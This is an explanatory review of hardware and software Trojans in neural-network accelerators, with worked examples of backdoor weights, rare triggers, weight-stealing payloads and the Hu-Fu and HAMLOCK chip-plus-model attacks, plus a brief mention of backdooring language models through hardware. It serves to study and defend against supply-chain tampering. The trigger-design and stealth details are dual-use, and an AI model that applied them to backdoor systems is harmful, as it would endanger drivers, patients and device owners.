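# Hardware and Software Trojans in Embedded Deep-Learning Accelerators

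## What is an embedded deep-learning accelerator, and who could tamper with it?

A deep-learning accelerator is a circuit that runs neural-network arithmetic quickly and with little power. An embedded accelerator does this inside a product such as a camera, a car or a medical instrument, so the product need not send its data to a distant server and wait for an answer. In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) say that networks moved from the cloud to such chips because of privacy and delay. They add that companies rushing to market outsource much of the hardware work.

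A finished device therefore tends to have many makers. One company trains the network, another sells the software that converts it for the chip, a third licenses the accelerator design, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) produces the silicon. Any of them could hide a Trojan, a malicious change that makes the network misbehave under conditions the attacker has chosen. How well they could hide it and make it work depends on what they can alter and how much they know about the network the device will run.

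### From training to the car's camera

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) set up and attacked a system that recognises traffic signs from a car's camera, using a commercial accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx. They describe the set-up in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

The developer first trains the network by showing it labelled photographs and adjusting its weights, the numbers that control its computations, in small steps that reduce the error. Warnecke and colleagues trained VGG-16, a common image-classifying network, on the German Traffic Sign dataset, with images scaled to 200 by 200 pixels. After training, the developer has a description of the layers and a long list of weights, usually stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

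Numbers of that kind take too much area and power on a small chip, so the next step is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often as an 8-bit integer. If the weights lie between α and β, the 8-bit version uses a step size s = (β − α)/255 and a zero point p₀ = −⌊α/s⌋ − 128, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. (Warnecke and colleagues print α·s where the zero point needs α/s.) A weight a becomes the integer ⌊a/s + p₀⌋, and any result outside −128 to 127 is set to the nearer limit. With weights between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.0078 and the zero point is 0, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 63, which represents about 0.494. A single unusually large weight widens the range, which increases the step size and changes almost every stored integer.

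Rounding the weights through quantization was enough to lower the traffic-sign network's accuracy on test images from 97.43% to 94.49%. A buyer who finds that the device does slightly worse than the original network could therefore attribute the difference to rounding rather than tampering, and may be correct.

A compiler then turns the quantized network into instructions for one particular accelerator and orders the weights to suit its memory. The software that quantizes and compiles the network is called the deployment toolchain. Xilinx's toolchain, Vitis AI, produces a single proprietary file that holds the layers, weights and instructions. Xilinx's tools can read the weights in the quantized file but not in the compiled one, so Warnecke and colleagues had to find them by compiling their own networks and comparing the results. The order changes again in the device's memory, so checking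 the network in the car against the quantized file means matching three different orderings of the same weights.

Loading puts the compiled file on the device. The carmaker may do this in the factory, a workshop may do it during a service, or the file may arrive in an over-the-air update. The trained network is then ready for inference, its everyday use. The camera delivers a frame, the car's processor passes the work to the accelerator one layer at a time, and the last layer gives each class of sign a score.

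Some toolchains handle the circuit as well as the model. *FINN-Tro* (2026) examines one of them, FINN, an open-source tool that, like hls4ml, generates an accelerator from a trained network.

### Inside the accelerator

Xilinx's accelerator, called a DPU, has the parts that most designs have in some form. Warnecke and colleagues consider Google's TPU similar enough for the same attack to work on it.

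A load unit fetches the weights and the camera image from external memory, ordinary memory chips that the accelerator shares with the processor. Each load instruction gives an address in external memory to read from and a place on the chip to write to, and can bring in 64 lines of 16 bytes each.

The data land in an on-chip buffer. In Warnecke and colleagues' configuration, the buffer has 34 banks of 2,048 lines, or about 1.1 megabytes. Sixteen banks hold the image and intermediate values, seventeen hold weights, and one holds biases (constants that the network adds to its sums). The seventeen weight banks can hold roughly 557,000 one-byte weights. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 alone have about 14.7 million, or 26 times as many, so the weights have to be loaded in pieces. The accelerator processes whatever piece is in the buffer and has no record of which network that piece belongs to.

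The next part is the multiply-accumulate array, a large block of identical units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Nearly all of a network's arithmetic takes this form. Many accelerators arrange the units as a systolic array, a grid through which the data move in step, while FINN generates a dataflow design with separate hardware for each layer. Finally, an output stage scales the totals back down and writes them to external memory. They become the input to the next layer or, after the last layer, the network's answer.

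### One layer in integers

A last layer with three inputs, three classes and invented values is enough to show the arithmetic. The real last layer has 1,024 inputs and 43 classes, so about 44,000 weights. In the example, one unit of input stands for 0.1 and one unit of weight for 0.01, so one unit of their product stands for 0.001. A plain stop sign produces the inputs 12, 4 and 1.

| Class | Weights | Bias | Integer sum | Logit |
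|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 50, −20, 30 | −20 | 600 − 80 + 30 − 20 = 530 | 0.530 |
| Right of way | −10, 60, 15 | 80 | −120 + 240 + 15 + 80 = 215 | 0.215 |
| Speed limit | 5, 25, −30 | 40 | 60 + 100 − 30 + 40 = 170 | 0.170 |

The score for each class is called its logit, and the class with the highest logit is the answer, here "stop". The sums outgrow eight bits almost immediately, so the hardware keeps its running totals in wider registers.

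Now suppose the third input responds strongly to a small yellow square, and somebody has stuck one on the sign. The inputs become 12, 4 and 20, and the sums become 1,100, 500 and −400. The network still correctly classifies the sign as "stop".

### How a circuit design becomes a chip

Engineers write a circuit as source code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how values move between storage elements on each clock cycle. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip.

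An ASIC is a chip whose circuit is fixed when a foundry manufactures it from the layout. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit the owner can reconfigure after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. Xilinx's DPU runs on an FPGA.

The DPU is also an IP core, a ready-made circuit design that a company licenses for use in a larger chip. Xilinx publishes the DPU's RTL on GitHub, encrypted under an industry standard for protecting such code. Warnecke and colleagues cite published attacks on that standard and conclude that an attacker could decrypt the core, change it and encrypt it again. If so, the encryption hinders buyers who want to inspect the core more than it hinders attackers.

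### Trojans, triggers, payloads and backdoors

A Trojan consists of a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. Pan and Mishra's *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* shows about the smallest possible hardware example. Three logic gates form the trigger, and the payload is one XOR gate, which flips a signal when the trigger outputs 1 and otherwise passes it on unchanged.

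Attackers want triggers that testers will not set off by accident. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes a combinational trigger, which fires when a particular pattern of bits appears on a set of wires at the same time. If each wire were independently 0 or 1 with equal probability on every cycle, a chip running at 300 million cycles a second would produce a given 32-wire pattern by chance about every 14 seconds. A 64-wire pattern would take nearly 2,000 years. Real signals are not this random, and an attacker who knows the design can choose ones that rarely change, so that a trigger with far fewer wires is just as rare. A sequential trigger fires only after a particular series of values on successive clock cycles.

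A trigger can also be a counter. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* gives the example of a Trojan in a self-driving car that stays dormant until the car has covered a certain mileage. A 30-bit counter of inferences takes about 414 days to fill at thirty frames a second, and few acceptance tests last that long.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present and normal answers otherwise. An attacker can add one to the small layer above by changing a single weight. Suppose the attacker raises the "right of way" weight on the third input from 15 to 127, the largest signed eight-bit value. For the plain stop sign, the "right of way" sum rises from 215 to 327, which is still below 530, so the network answers correctly. With the yellow square on the sign, the sum is 2,740, which exceeds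 1,100, so the car reads the stop sign as right of way.

The attacker could make that change in the model file or in the toolchain. A circuit in the load unit could also swap the weight on its way into the buffer, and the file would then show no change. Alternatively, a circuit in the output stage could leave the weights alone and add 1,000 to the "right of way" total whenever the square is in view. All of these attacks produce the same wrong answer, but they leave different traces.

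Researchers evaluate a backdoor by its attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it must stay near normal for the backdoor to go unnoticed. Some Trojans are not backdoors and can instead leak data or shut the chip down.

### Accidental flaws and run-time faults

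Intent separates a Trojan from a bug. *SALTY* (2025), a paper on detection, defines hardware Trojans as intentional malicious modifications. The definition is sound but gives a reviewer little help, because a netlist does not show intent. *Design for Assurance* (2023) acknowledges that "there is no strict line" between a Trojan and a design flaw that tests seldom reach. A reviewer who finds an undocumented circuit can usually establish what it does, but may not be able to tell whether someone meant harm or forgot to remove a debugging feature. The buyer may have to reject the part without ever finding out.

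Faults that an attacker induces while the device runs are easier to distinguish from Trojans, because nobody has planted anything in the design. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and if those rows hold weights, the network changes. Other attackers have used lasers in the laboratory. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its Trojan, which is inserted at design time and works every time, with Rowhammer, which needs access to the running device and depends on luck. Warnecke and colleagues cite one study in which a single flip could take days, and another in which an attack on a quantized network needed several flips. A flip in external memory also alters weights that the processor can read back and check, whereas the copy in external memory stays correct when a Trojan in the load unit swaps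 a weight inside the accelerator.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or IP vendor that alters the multiply-accumulate unit so that it wears out early. The chip passes its tests after manufacture and starts making errors later. This is a Trojan because the alteration is deliberate, but to the device's owner the errors would look like ordinary ageing.

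### Who can alter what, and who can see the model

The table sets out the usual position of each supplier. One company may fill several of these roles, and contracts vary.

| Supplier | What it can alter | What it can see of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, layers, weights | All of it as delivered, but not the buyer's later retraining or quantization |
| Toolchain vendor | Quantized weights, instructions, memory order; with some tools, the circuit or bitstream too | The tool processes the whole model, even if the vendor never receives a copy |
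| IP vendor | RTL or netlist of its core | Usually nothing, since the core comes before the model |
| Design house | RTL, netlist, layout, and other companies' cores inside the chip | Nothing for a general-purpose chip; layers, weights and sample images for a custom one |
| Foundry | Layout, masks, manufacturing process | Nothing if the weights load at run time; the weights if they are fixed in the chip |
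| Board maker | Choice of chips, wiring, memory contents, sometimes keys | The compiled file, if it installs it and the file is not encrypted |
| Updater | Model file and driver software; on an FPGA, the bitstream | Every version it delivers |

The toolchain row includes hardware design tools as well as neural-network software. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that these tools could insert a Trojan while turning RTL into a netlist. The point about copies also applies here, because even if a vendor keeps a promise never to collect its customers' models, a doctored version of its tool would still have access to each model on the customer's computer when it writes the output.

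A design house is well placed to tamper with an accelerator because it assembles the components. Encryption does not keep it out. *Socio-network Analysis of RTL Designs for Hardware Trojan Localization* (2019) notes that a system integrator legitimately holds the keys to any encrypted cores it has licensed. On a custom job, the design house also learns about the network. Odetola and colleagues assume that the hardware designer receives the layers, the weights and a set of validation images for checking the result, but no training data. They needed only 100 such images to find values that a layer seldom produces, which make good triggers. Amgain and colleagues go further and assume that the manufacturer can edit the weights before it builds the chip.

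Tampering is harder for a foundry, which receives a finished layout and would have to work out what its parts do before changing them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) looks at foundries that add circuitry, which requires empty space on the chip.

Accounts that focus on the chip tend to miss the last two rows of the table. *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to threats against FPGA-based systems, does cover them. It lists tampering during assembly or key loading, compromised circuit boards, and an attacker who replaces the configuration file on the device. In August 2026 the agency published a catalog for ASICs, which has 18 categories of compromise according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026). But Rambus, a company that sells chip designs,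 points out that the accompanying best-practice report leaves out firmware and software running on the chip. A buyer who followed every recommendation in that report could still install a tampered model.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, covers chips in general and ranks combinations of suppliers by how dangerous they would be if they colluded. A designer, integrator and manufacturer together score 10 out of 10. The score is 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. Removing the designer lowers it more because designers know the circuit well enough to choose a rare trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to squeeze in extra hardware that is easier to find. The scores show only the order of the combinations, not how much more dangerous one is than another.

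I think two things limit how far that ranking carries over to accelerators.

Rekhi and colleagues hold that Trojans can enter a chip only before packaging. They include testing among the stages to secure, because a compromised test stage could let bad chips through, but exclude provisioning (the loading of keys and other data), deployment and end of life. These exclusions are reasonable for the circuit of an ASIC. But Warnecke and colleagues point out that on an FPGA, anyone who obtains the bitstream and can get past its protection can change the circuit after the device is in service.

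The ranking also does not account for the model. The suppliers in the table with the most control over the circuit mostly cannot see the network that will run on it, which is why researchers long considered hardware-only Trojans inflexible. Warnecke and colleagues get around this by splitting the work between someone who alters the accelerator early on and someone who gains access to the finished car, extracts its network and programs the Trojan to match. Neither needs to know the details of the other's part. The two could be an IP vendor and a workshop mechanic, a combination the NIST scale does not score.

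## Why were hardware Trojans thought to be inflexible?

Li, Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University claimed in *Hu-Fu* (2018) that a Trojan confined to the chip could do only simple things. They wrote that hardware alone can break a system down or swap two of its outputs, but cannot make a face-recognition system accept a chosen stranger as somebody it knows, or lower accuracy slightly while staying hard to discover.

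They used the claim to justify attacking the chip and the network together, supporting it with examples but no measurements, and said little about why it should be true. The reasons have to come from how accelerators work and from later papers by researchers who ran into the same obstacles.

### What a circuit in the chip has to work with

An attacker usually has to design the circuit before the model exists, and so lacks the information needed to cause a particular wrong answer. To add 1,000 to the "right of way" total, as in the earlier example, the attacker needs to know which of the 43 outputs means "right of way" and how large the totals normally are. The carmaker chooses the numbering, and each new round of training or quantization can change the scale. The attacker could still design a circuit that swaps outputs 11 and 14, but would not know which two signs it confused.

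Even if a Trojan's designer knew the whole network, the circuit would still handle only small pieces of data at a time. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels takes up 120,000 bytes, and one load instruction on the Xilinx accelerator fetches at most 1,024, so one frame needs at least 118 loads. If memory holds the image row by row, with the three colour values of each pixel side by side, a patch of 30 by 30 pixels lies in thirty strips of 90 bytes that start 600 bytes apart. Reading the whole patch takes about eighteen loads, and most of the data they fetch lies outside it. A Trojan in the load unit would have to keep track of its position in the image throughout. One in a multiply-accumulate unit would have even less information, since the unit receives only two numbers and a running total.

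The network's final scores can also arrive piecemeal. The Trojan in *FINN-Tro* swaps two of these scores (logits), but the last layer outputs them as a stream, so the design includes an extra buffer that collects all ten before changing any.

Storing ten scores takes little memory, but more ambitious attacks need a lot, and the network already occupies the accelerator's memory. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria et al., 2026) considers steering a language model's replies from the chip alone by adding a stored vector to the model's intermediate values. Such vectors can have thousands of entries, and keeping only a few made the attack much weaker.

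Recognising a person is harder still, because changes in angle, light and expression alter almost every pixel in a photograph of a face. A network needs millions of multiplications to handle this variation. ResNet-20, the small network used in Li and colleagues' experiments, has about 270,000 weights in its usual form. If a Trojan contained its own copy at one byte per weight, the copy would fill a quarter of the Xilinx accelerator's 1.1-megabyte buffer, and the Trojan would also need the arithmetic units to run it on every frame. That much extra circuitry would be obvious in the chip's area and power figures.

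### What it costs to match a pattern

A hardware Trojan can use less circuitry by comparing some pixels with a fixed pattern instead of trying to recognise anything. The HAMLOCK paper, by Amgain and colleagues, discusses an earlier Trojan by Ye and colleagues that checks 72 bits of the input this way. The paper describes the 72 bits as a 3 by 3 colour window, but nine pixels at eight bits each cover only one colour channel. All three channels would take 216 bits.

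Their objection is that the circuit needed to check for a pattern grows in proportion to the pattern's length. This growth is easy to measure on an FPGA, which builds logic from look-up tables (LUTs). Each LUT is a small memory that can compute any function of, typically, six bits, so one LUT can check six bits against a fixed pattern. Further LUTs combine the results six at a time.

| Patch | Bits to compare | LUTs needed |
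|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, one channel | 72 | 15 |
| 3 by 3, colour | 216 | 43 |
| 30 by 30, colour | 21,600 | 4,321 |

The complete digit-recognition accelerator that Odetola and colleagues attacked has 42,360 LUTs, so the largest of these matchers would make it a tenth larger. An attacker could save logic by comparing the bytes as they arrive and reusing one small comparator, but the Trojan would then have to store all 21,600 bits of the pattern. Checking only a few of the pixels would be simpler. The attacker can also usually choose a small pattern, so the extra hardware needed for larger patterns is a weaker objection than it seems.

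A worse problem is that exact matching breaks very easily. If the patch moves by one pixel, the circuit compares each stored value with the wrong pixel. If the light changes a little, a pixel may go from 127 to 128, which changes all eight bits, from 01111111 to 10000000. Ignoring the lower bits doesn't fully solve this, because some values will always lie next to a point where the higher bits change. A range check on every pixel tolerates small changes, but it takes two comparisons per value and lets more ordinary images trigger the Trojan. A pure white patch still matches in brighter light because its values are already at the maximum, but a patch of overexposed cloud has the same values and would match too.

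A matcher has to check every position where the trigger could appear, and a 3 by 3 patch fits into a 200 by 200 image in 39,204 places. A sticker on a real road sign also appears to change in size, angle and sharpness as the car approaches. A matcher that coped with all of this would be close to being an image-recognition network.

These problems affect triggers that have to pass through a camera. An attacker who can send image files straight to the device avoids them, because every bit then arrives as intended. A reviewer should establish early which kind of access an attacker would have.

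### Trojans built from hardware alone

The first designs made trade-offs to work within these limits. The attack in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) aimed to misclassify only one image, chosen in advance. The attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, as a foundry would if the designer had wired them into the chip, but has no training or test data.

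The attacker runs the chosen image through a copy of the network and notes the values that reach one particular layer. When the Trojan detects those values, it changes a few of the layer's outputs, and the error spreads through the later layers to the final answer. To find which outputs to change, Clements and Lao adapted a technique for making adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The technique ranks the neurons by how strongly each one affects the final scores.

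Their best-known result is that altering 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two of 5,880, was enough to attack a seven-layer network for handwritten digits. The abstract gives this figure for forcing a class chosen by the attacker, but the detailed results give it for the easier task of causing any wrong answer. Forcing a chosen class took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons, and worked 99% of the time. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, doing so took about nine of the 1,024 neurons in the fifth layer and worked every time. The networks' answers on the ordinary test images did not change in any of the experiments.

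These counts cover only the payload, not the trigger. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the digit network's fifth layer receives 3,920 values from the fourth, and the trigger has to check whether they resemble the chosen image closely enough. Clements and Lao worked in software and drew the trigger only as a block diagram, so how much hardware it would need is unknown. Odetola and colleagues object, more practically, that the device's user may never show it the chosen image.

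Their own design, the input interception attack of 2019, triggers without the attacker's help, but the attacker can't control when. They looked at the values that their 100 validation images produced in one of the last layers and picked ranges between three and four standard deviations from the average, such as 1,833 to 1,943. When any value in that layer falls within a chosen range, the Trojan replaces the next image with one the attacker has stored on the chip, then resets. The Trojan doesn't change the network's weights or arithmetic, so the accelerator correctly classifies the stored image instead of the real input.

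This used 0.9% more LUTs on the digit accelerator and about 2% more on one for CIFAR-10. The Trojan fired on 20 of 1,000 test images. At thirty frames a second, that is once every 1.7 seconds, a rate Odetola and colleagues call stealthy. They do not report how many answers changed. If most did, a tester who compared the chip's answers with the software model's, image by image, would probably notice within a few hundred images. Overall accuracy would drop by up to two points, which a tester who checked nothing else might blame on quantization.

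Also in 2019, Zhao, Hu and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Santa Barbara, described a better-placed Trojan in *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*. It sits in the memory controller, the circuit through which data pass between the accelerator and external memory. Certain input images trigger it, and it then corrupts the intermediate values that the layers write to memory and read back. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a trigger with a fractal pattern, which repeats at smaller scales, and a controller that checks memory traffic for similarity. Amgain and colleagues mention the ratio of white to black as another triggering feature.

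Such statistics tolerate small changes that would prevent an exact match. Amgain and colleagues doubt that they would work for a backdoor, because the same sticker would give different statistics on different backgrounds, and telling these apart would take many more comparators and a circuit to track them. This is plausible, but they did not build such a Trojan or measure its overhead.

Most of the hardware-only work from 2025 and 2026 aims to reduce accuracy more with less circuitry, rather than to recognise anything subtle. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack on an accelerator whose neurons exchange pulses, as nerve cells do. The network identifies the suit on a playing card. The Trojan drives a single neuron in the first layer to its maximum, after which the network classifies every card as hearts. On an FPGA, the Trojan added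 62 LUTs to the original 44,704. The infected design had eight fewer flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) than the clean one, which suggests that variation from the design tools can be as large as the Trojan.

Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the weights that most affect accuracy. They tested groups of weights, kept the groups whose alteration hurt accuracy, and halved them repeatedly until typically five to seven weights remained. Setting those weights to zero lowered accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on average over five tests, and reversing their signs lowered it by 48.1. They reported 0.3% to 0.4% added hardware. They measured the accuracy losses in software, and their attacker needs all the weights and a set of validation images.

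Their trigger is less impressive than their payload. They call it extremely rare, with a probability of one in 100,000. If that means one image in 100,000, a camera running at thirty frames a second would set off the Trojan about every 55 minutes. If the figure refers to clock cycles instead, a chip running at 100 million cycles a second would set it off a thousand times a second.

*FINN-Tro* cites a 2026 article by Dharavath and colleagues among studies of attacks that need very little extra hardware to cause severe accuracy loss in accelerators, including those for transformers, the networks behind language models.

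### Which part of the claim was a real limit?

A counter is enough to let a hardware Trojan lower accuracy slightly, so the claim that hardware cannot do this was wrong. One version of the *FINN-Tro* Trojan lowers the score of a single class on every fifth image. On a real FPGA board, this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.19% to 83.29%, a smaller loss than Warnecke and colleagues got from quantization alone.

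An attacker can choose the accuracy loss in advance by setting how often the Trojan acts. Another version forces the answer "3" on every image, which cuts accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%, a loss of 82.84 points. If it acts on every fifth image, the loss should be a fifth of that, leaving accuracy of 76.39%; the measured figure was 76.20%. On every hundredth image, the loss would be about 0.8 points. Li and colleagues list sequential triggers among the available kinds, so this kind of control was possible in 2018.

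Their statement about strangers is partly right. An attacker who only wants to get through a door does not need a Trojan that recognises anybody. While active, the Trojan can raise an authorised employee's score for whoever is at the camera. The attacker must know which output belongs to that employee and be at the camera while the Trojan is active, and anyone else there during that time will get in too. The *FINN-Tro* payload that classifies every digit as a "3" works in much the same way.

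Li and colleagues wanted a more selective system, one that accepts a particular stranger from ordinary photographs and treats everyone else correctly. Telling one face from all others takes stored numbers and a lot of arithmetic, and a few hundred added gates are too few to hold those numbers or do that arithmetic.

But the accelerator already does a lot of arithmetic on every image, and a Trojan can tap the results with little more than some extra wires. Clements and Lao did this in 2018, using the values inside a layer as the trigger instead of the pixels, though only for a single image. If the attacker can also adjust the network, as in HAMLOCK, the trigger circuit can be small enough to check just a few bits. The physical limit therefore applies to a circuit that has to recognise inputs on its own, but Li and colleagues stated it as a limit on hardware Trojans in general.

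The other obstacles depended on circumstances. A design house with a custom order knows the model before it finishes the circuit. An FPGA's circuit can change after the model exists, and even a fixed circuit can include memory that someone fills in later, as the Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues does. Most early designs were inflexible because their trigger and payload were settled before manufacture, which silicon does not require.

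The physical limit is therefore little reassurance to a buyer, because it rules out only a very small circuit that recognises a new face by itself.

### Why simple payloads can still do serious harm

Li and colleagues conceded that hardware Trojans could, among other things, exchange two outputs, which is dangerous enough. On a traffic-sign network, the swap could make every stop sign read as right of way. With 43 equally common classes, swapping two lowers overall accuracy by only about four and a half percentage points, because the other 41 work as before. A tester would have to look at the results class by class to find the problem. On a medical device with only two answers, "disease" and "no disease", the same payload reverses every diagnosis.

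The damage also depends on how the rest of the product uses the network's output. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) attacks a driver-assistance system that estimates a car's distance from the size of the box drawn around it. The attack poisons the training data so that a patch on a car makes the network draw a slightly smaller box. It leaves the chip unchanged, although *FINN-Tro* discusses it among hardware Trojans. The average error in the estimated distance rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres on the affected cars, enough to delay a collision warning. The network still found the cars and labelled them correctly, and its standard accuracy score barely changed. A box is only a few numbers in the accelerator's output, so a hardware payload that scaled them down would need very little arithmetic, although it would still need a trigger.

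Slow damage is difficult to attribute to anyone. According to a conference paper summary published by IEEE, the engineering association, researchers built six Trojans that gradually reduce a network's accuracy by altering its most influential weights, and tested them on an FPGA. A gradual decline looks like the effect of a dirty lens or a change in the images the device receives, so the owner may retrain the network and keep using it rather than investigate, as they would after a sudden failure.

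A payload can also do harm without changing any answer that customers rely on. In *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues designed a payload that steals the network's weights from an analog accelerator, which stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and computes sums by adding currents. The payload is a switched short circuit that diverts current away from every output converter except one, so the chip's power consumption reveals the weights connected to that converter, cell by cell.

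The attacker buys a finished device, sends it images with certain pixel patterns to operate the switch, and records its power consumption with an oscilloscope. In simulations on a small digit-recognition network, this attack recovered over 90% of the weights. Whoever inserts the Trojan needs to know the network's general structure but none of its weights. The trigger requires the pixels to match exactly, which works reliably because the attacker supplies the images directly instead of through a camera.

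## What changes when the Trojan is split between the chip and the model?

An attacker who can alter both the model and the chip can have the network recognize the trigger, so the added circuit only has to read a few bits or switch something off. Neither part gives the wrong answer alone, so a buyer could test the model file on an ordinary computer, test the chip with a clean model, and get correct answers both times.

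Hu-Fu, a 2018 attack by Li and colleagues, hides a smaller network among the weights of an ordinary one, and a circuit in the chip can cut out the rest of the network. HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2026, changes as few as one neuron in the model and uses the chip to produce the wrong answer.

### Hu-Fu hides a small network inside a larger one

The attacker in Hu-Fu supplies the accelerator and the deployment toolchain and can interfere with training, but cannot control the images that users later show the device. The trigger therefore comes from the chip, and could be a signal on a single pin, a series of events or a change in voltage.

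Most networks have more weights than they need, and engineers often remove some to save power. Li and colleagues exploit this redundancy. They choose a subset of the weights, called the subnet, set all the others to zero, and train the subnet on the attacker's task, for example with the labels "airplane" and "automobile" swapped. They then freeze the subnet and train the remaining weights on the correct labels until those weights compensate for the subnet's errors and the whole network gives correct answers.

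Once triggered, the chip zeroes every product that involves one of the remaining weights. Hu-Fu does this throughout the network's convolutional layers. In the earlier stop-sign example, "stop" beat "right of way" by 530 to 215. Suppose the subnet contributes 100 to "stop" and 300 to "right of way", and the remaining weights contribute 430 and −85. With only the subnet's contributions left, "right of way" wins by 300 to 100.

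The circuit for this can be tiny. An accelerator's processing units already have a reset signal that sets a value to zero. On an FPGA, Li and colleagues therefore needed only one more wire and an OR gate, which fitted into a logic block already in use. They based this result on a simple simulation and did not build the device.

The subnet has to match the order in which the chip does its sums. For accelerators that process all nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter together, Li and colleagues kept the five weights that form a cross. For accelerators that process several input channels together (a channel is one sheet of values, such as the red values of a photograph), they kept two channels out of every eight, which leaves the subnet with a much smaller share of the weights.

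Both layouts were tested with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the original network was 91.79% accurate. With the cross-shaped subnet, accuracy was 91.78% without the trigger. With the trigger, the network classified 95.2% of airplanes as automobiles and 90.1% of automobiles as airplanes, an average success rate of 92.6%, and accuracy on the other eight classes fell only slightly. With the channel layout, accuracy without the trigger was 91.61% and the success rate was 70.4%.

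In the face-recognition test, the Trojan swapped two people's names every time in both layouts, and overall accuracy stayed above 99%. The perfect swap rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. The data had 100 video frames for each of 1,283 people, and Li and colleagues kept a tenth of the frames for testing. If they split the frames evenly across people, the two swapped people had about 20 test images between them, and many of those were probably near-copies of training frames from the same videos.

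Their more interesting test was whether the Trojan could make the network identify a stranger as someone it knew, which they had said hardware alone could not do. They removed the politician Andrés Manuel López Obrador from the normal training data, then gave the subnet ten pictures of him labelled as Frank Beamer, an American football coach. With the cross-shaped subnet, the network identified him as Beamer 78.9% of the time when triggered and 12.2% when untriggered. With the channel layout, it did so 70% of the time when triggered and 44.4% when untriggered.

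All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 90, so the test set was probably his other 90 frames. In the channel layout, then, the system mistook a stranger for an authorised person in 40 of 90 frames while the Trojan was supposed to be dormant. Requiring high confidence would not help the attacker much there, because the network's average confidence in the match was 0.63 untriggered and 0.75 triggered. It would help in the cross layout, where the averages were 0.49 and 0.92. A tester would notice the untriggered matches only by trying that man's face, which nobody would have a reason to do.

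Amgain and colleagues object that Hu-Fu requires physical access to a wire on the deployed device, and that reserving weights for the attack raises the hardware cost. Neither objection is very convincing, because the wire is only the simplest of the triggers that Li and colleagues list, and the attack adds no weights to the network.

A bigger weakness is that the model file contains the entire malicious network. Anyone who guessed which weights form the subnet could set the others to zero on an ordinary computer and see the network classify airplanes as automobiles. The attacker also has to train the whole network, so nearly every weight differs from what training without the Trojan would have produced.

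### HAMLOCK leaves only a signal in the model

HAMLOCK keeps the wrong answer out of the model entirely. Amgain and colleagues consider two kinds of victim. The first downloads an already altered model from a public repository that has scanned it for backdoors. The second trains a clean model and sends it to a hardware company, which alters the model before building the accelerator. In both cases the hardware company sees the whole model.

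The trigger is a small patch in the image. Let x be a clean image, δ the patch, and m a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The triggered image is then

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

The attacker picks a neuron in the network's first layer with weights w and bias b, so its value before any further processing is a(x) = w·x + b. The attack needs a threshold τ such that

a(x) < τ < a(x′) for every clean image x.

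Ordinary neurons do not meet this condition, even in a network with a conventional backdoor. Amgain and colleagues checked one and found that the values for clean and triggered images overlapped. HAMLOCK therefore sets the neuron's weights to zero everywhere outside the patch, so w·x′ equals w·δ whatever the background. The attacker also matches the patch to the weights, or the weights to the patch, so that the patch produces a very high value.

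Suppose the neuron reads a greyscale patch of nine pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Five of its weights are 0.5, four are −0.5, the bias is −2 and the threshold is 0. The ideal trigger is white on the five positive weights and black on the four negative ones, which gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. An all-white patch gives 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is below the threshold. If poor light changes the trigger's white and black to 0.9 and 0.1, the neuron's value is 0.05, which is still above the threshold, but a circuit that compared the pixels with a stored pattern bit by bit would miss the trigger.

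This tolerance has limits. At 0.85 and 0.15, the value falls below zero and the Trojan stays off. The experiments also used patches pasted into a corner of the image file, not stickers photographed on a road sign, so it is unknown how well the trigger works when captured by a camera.

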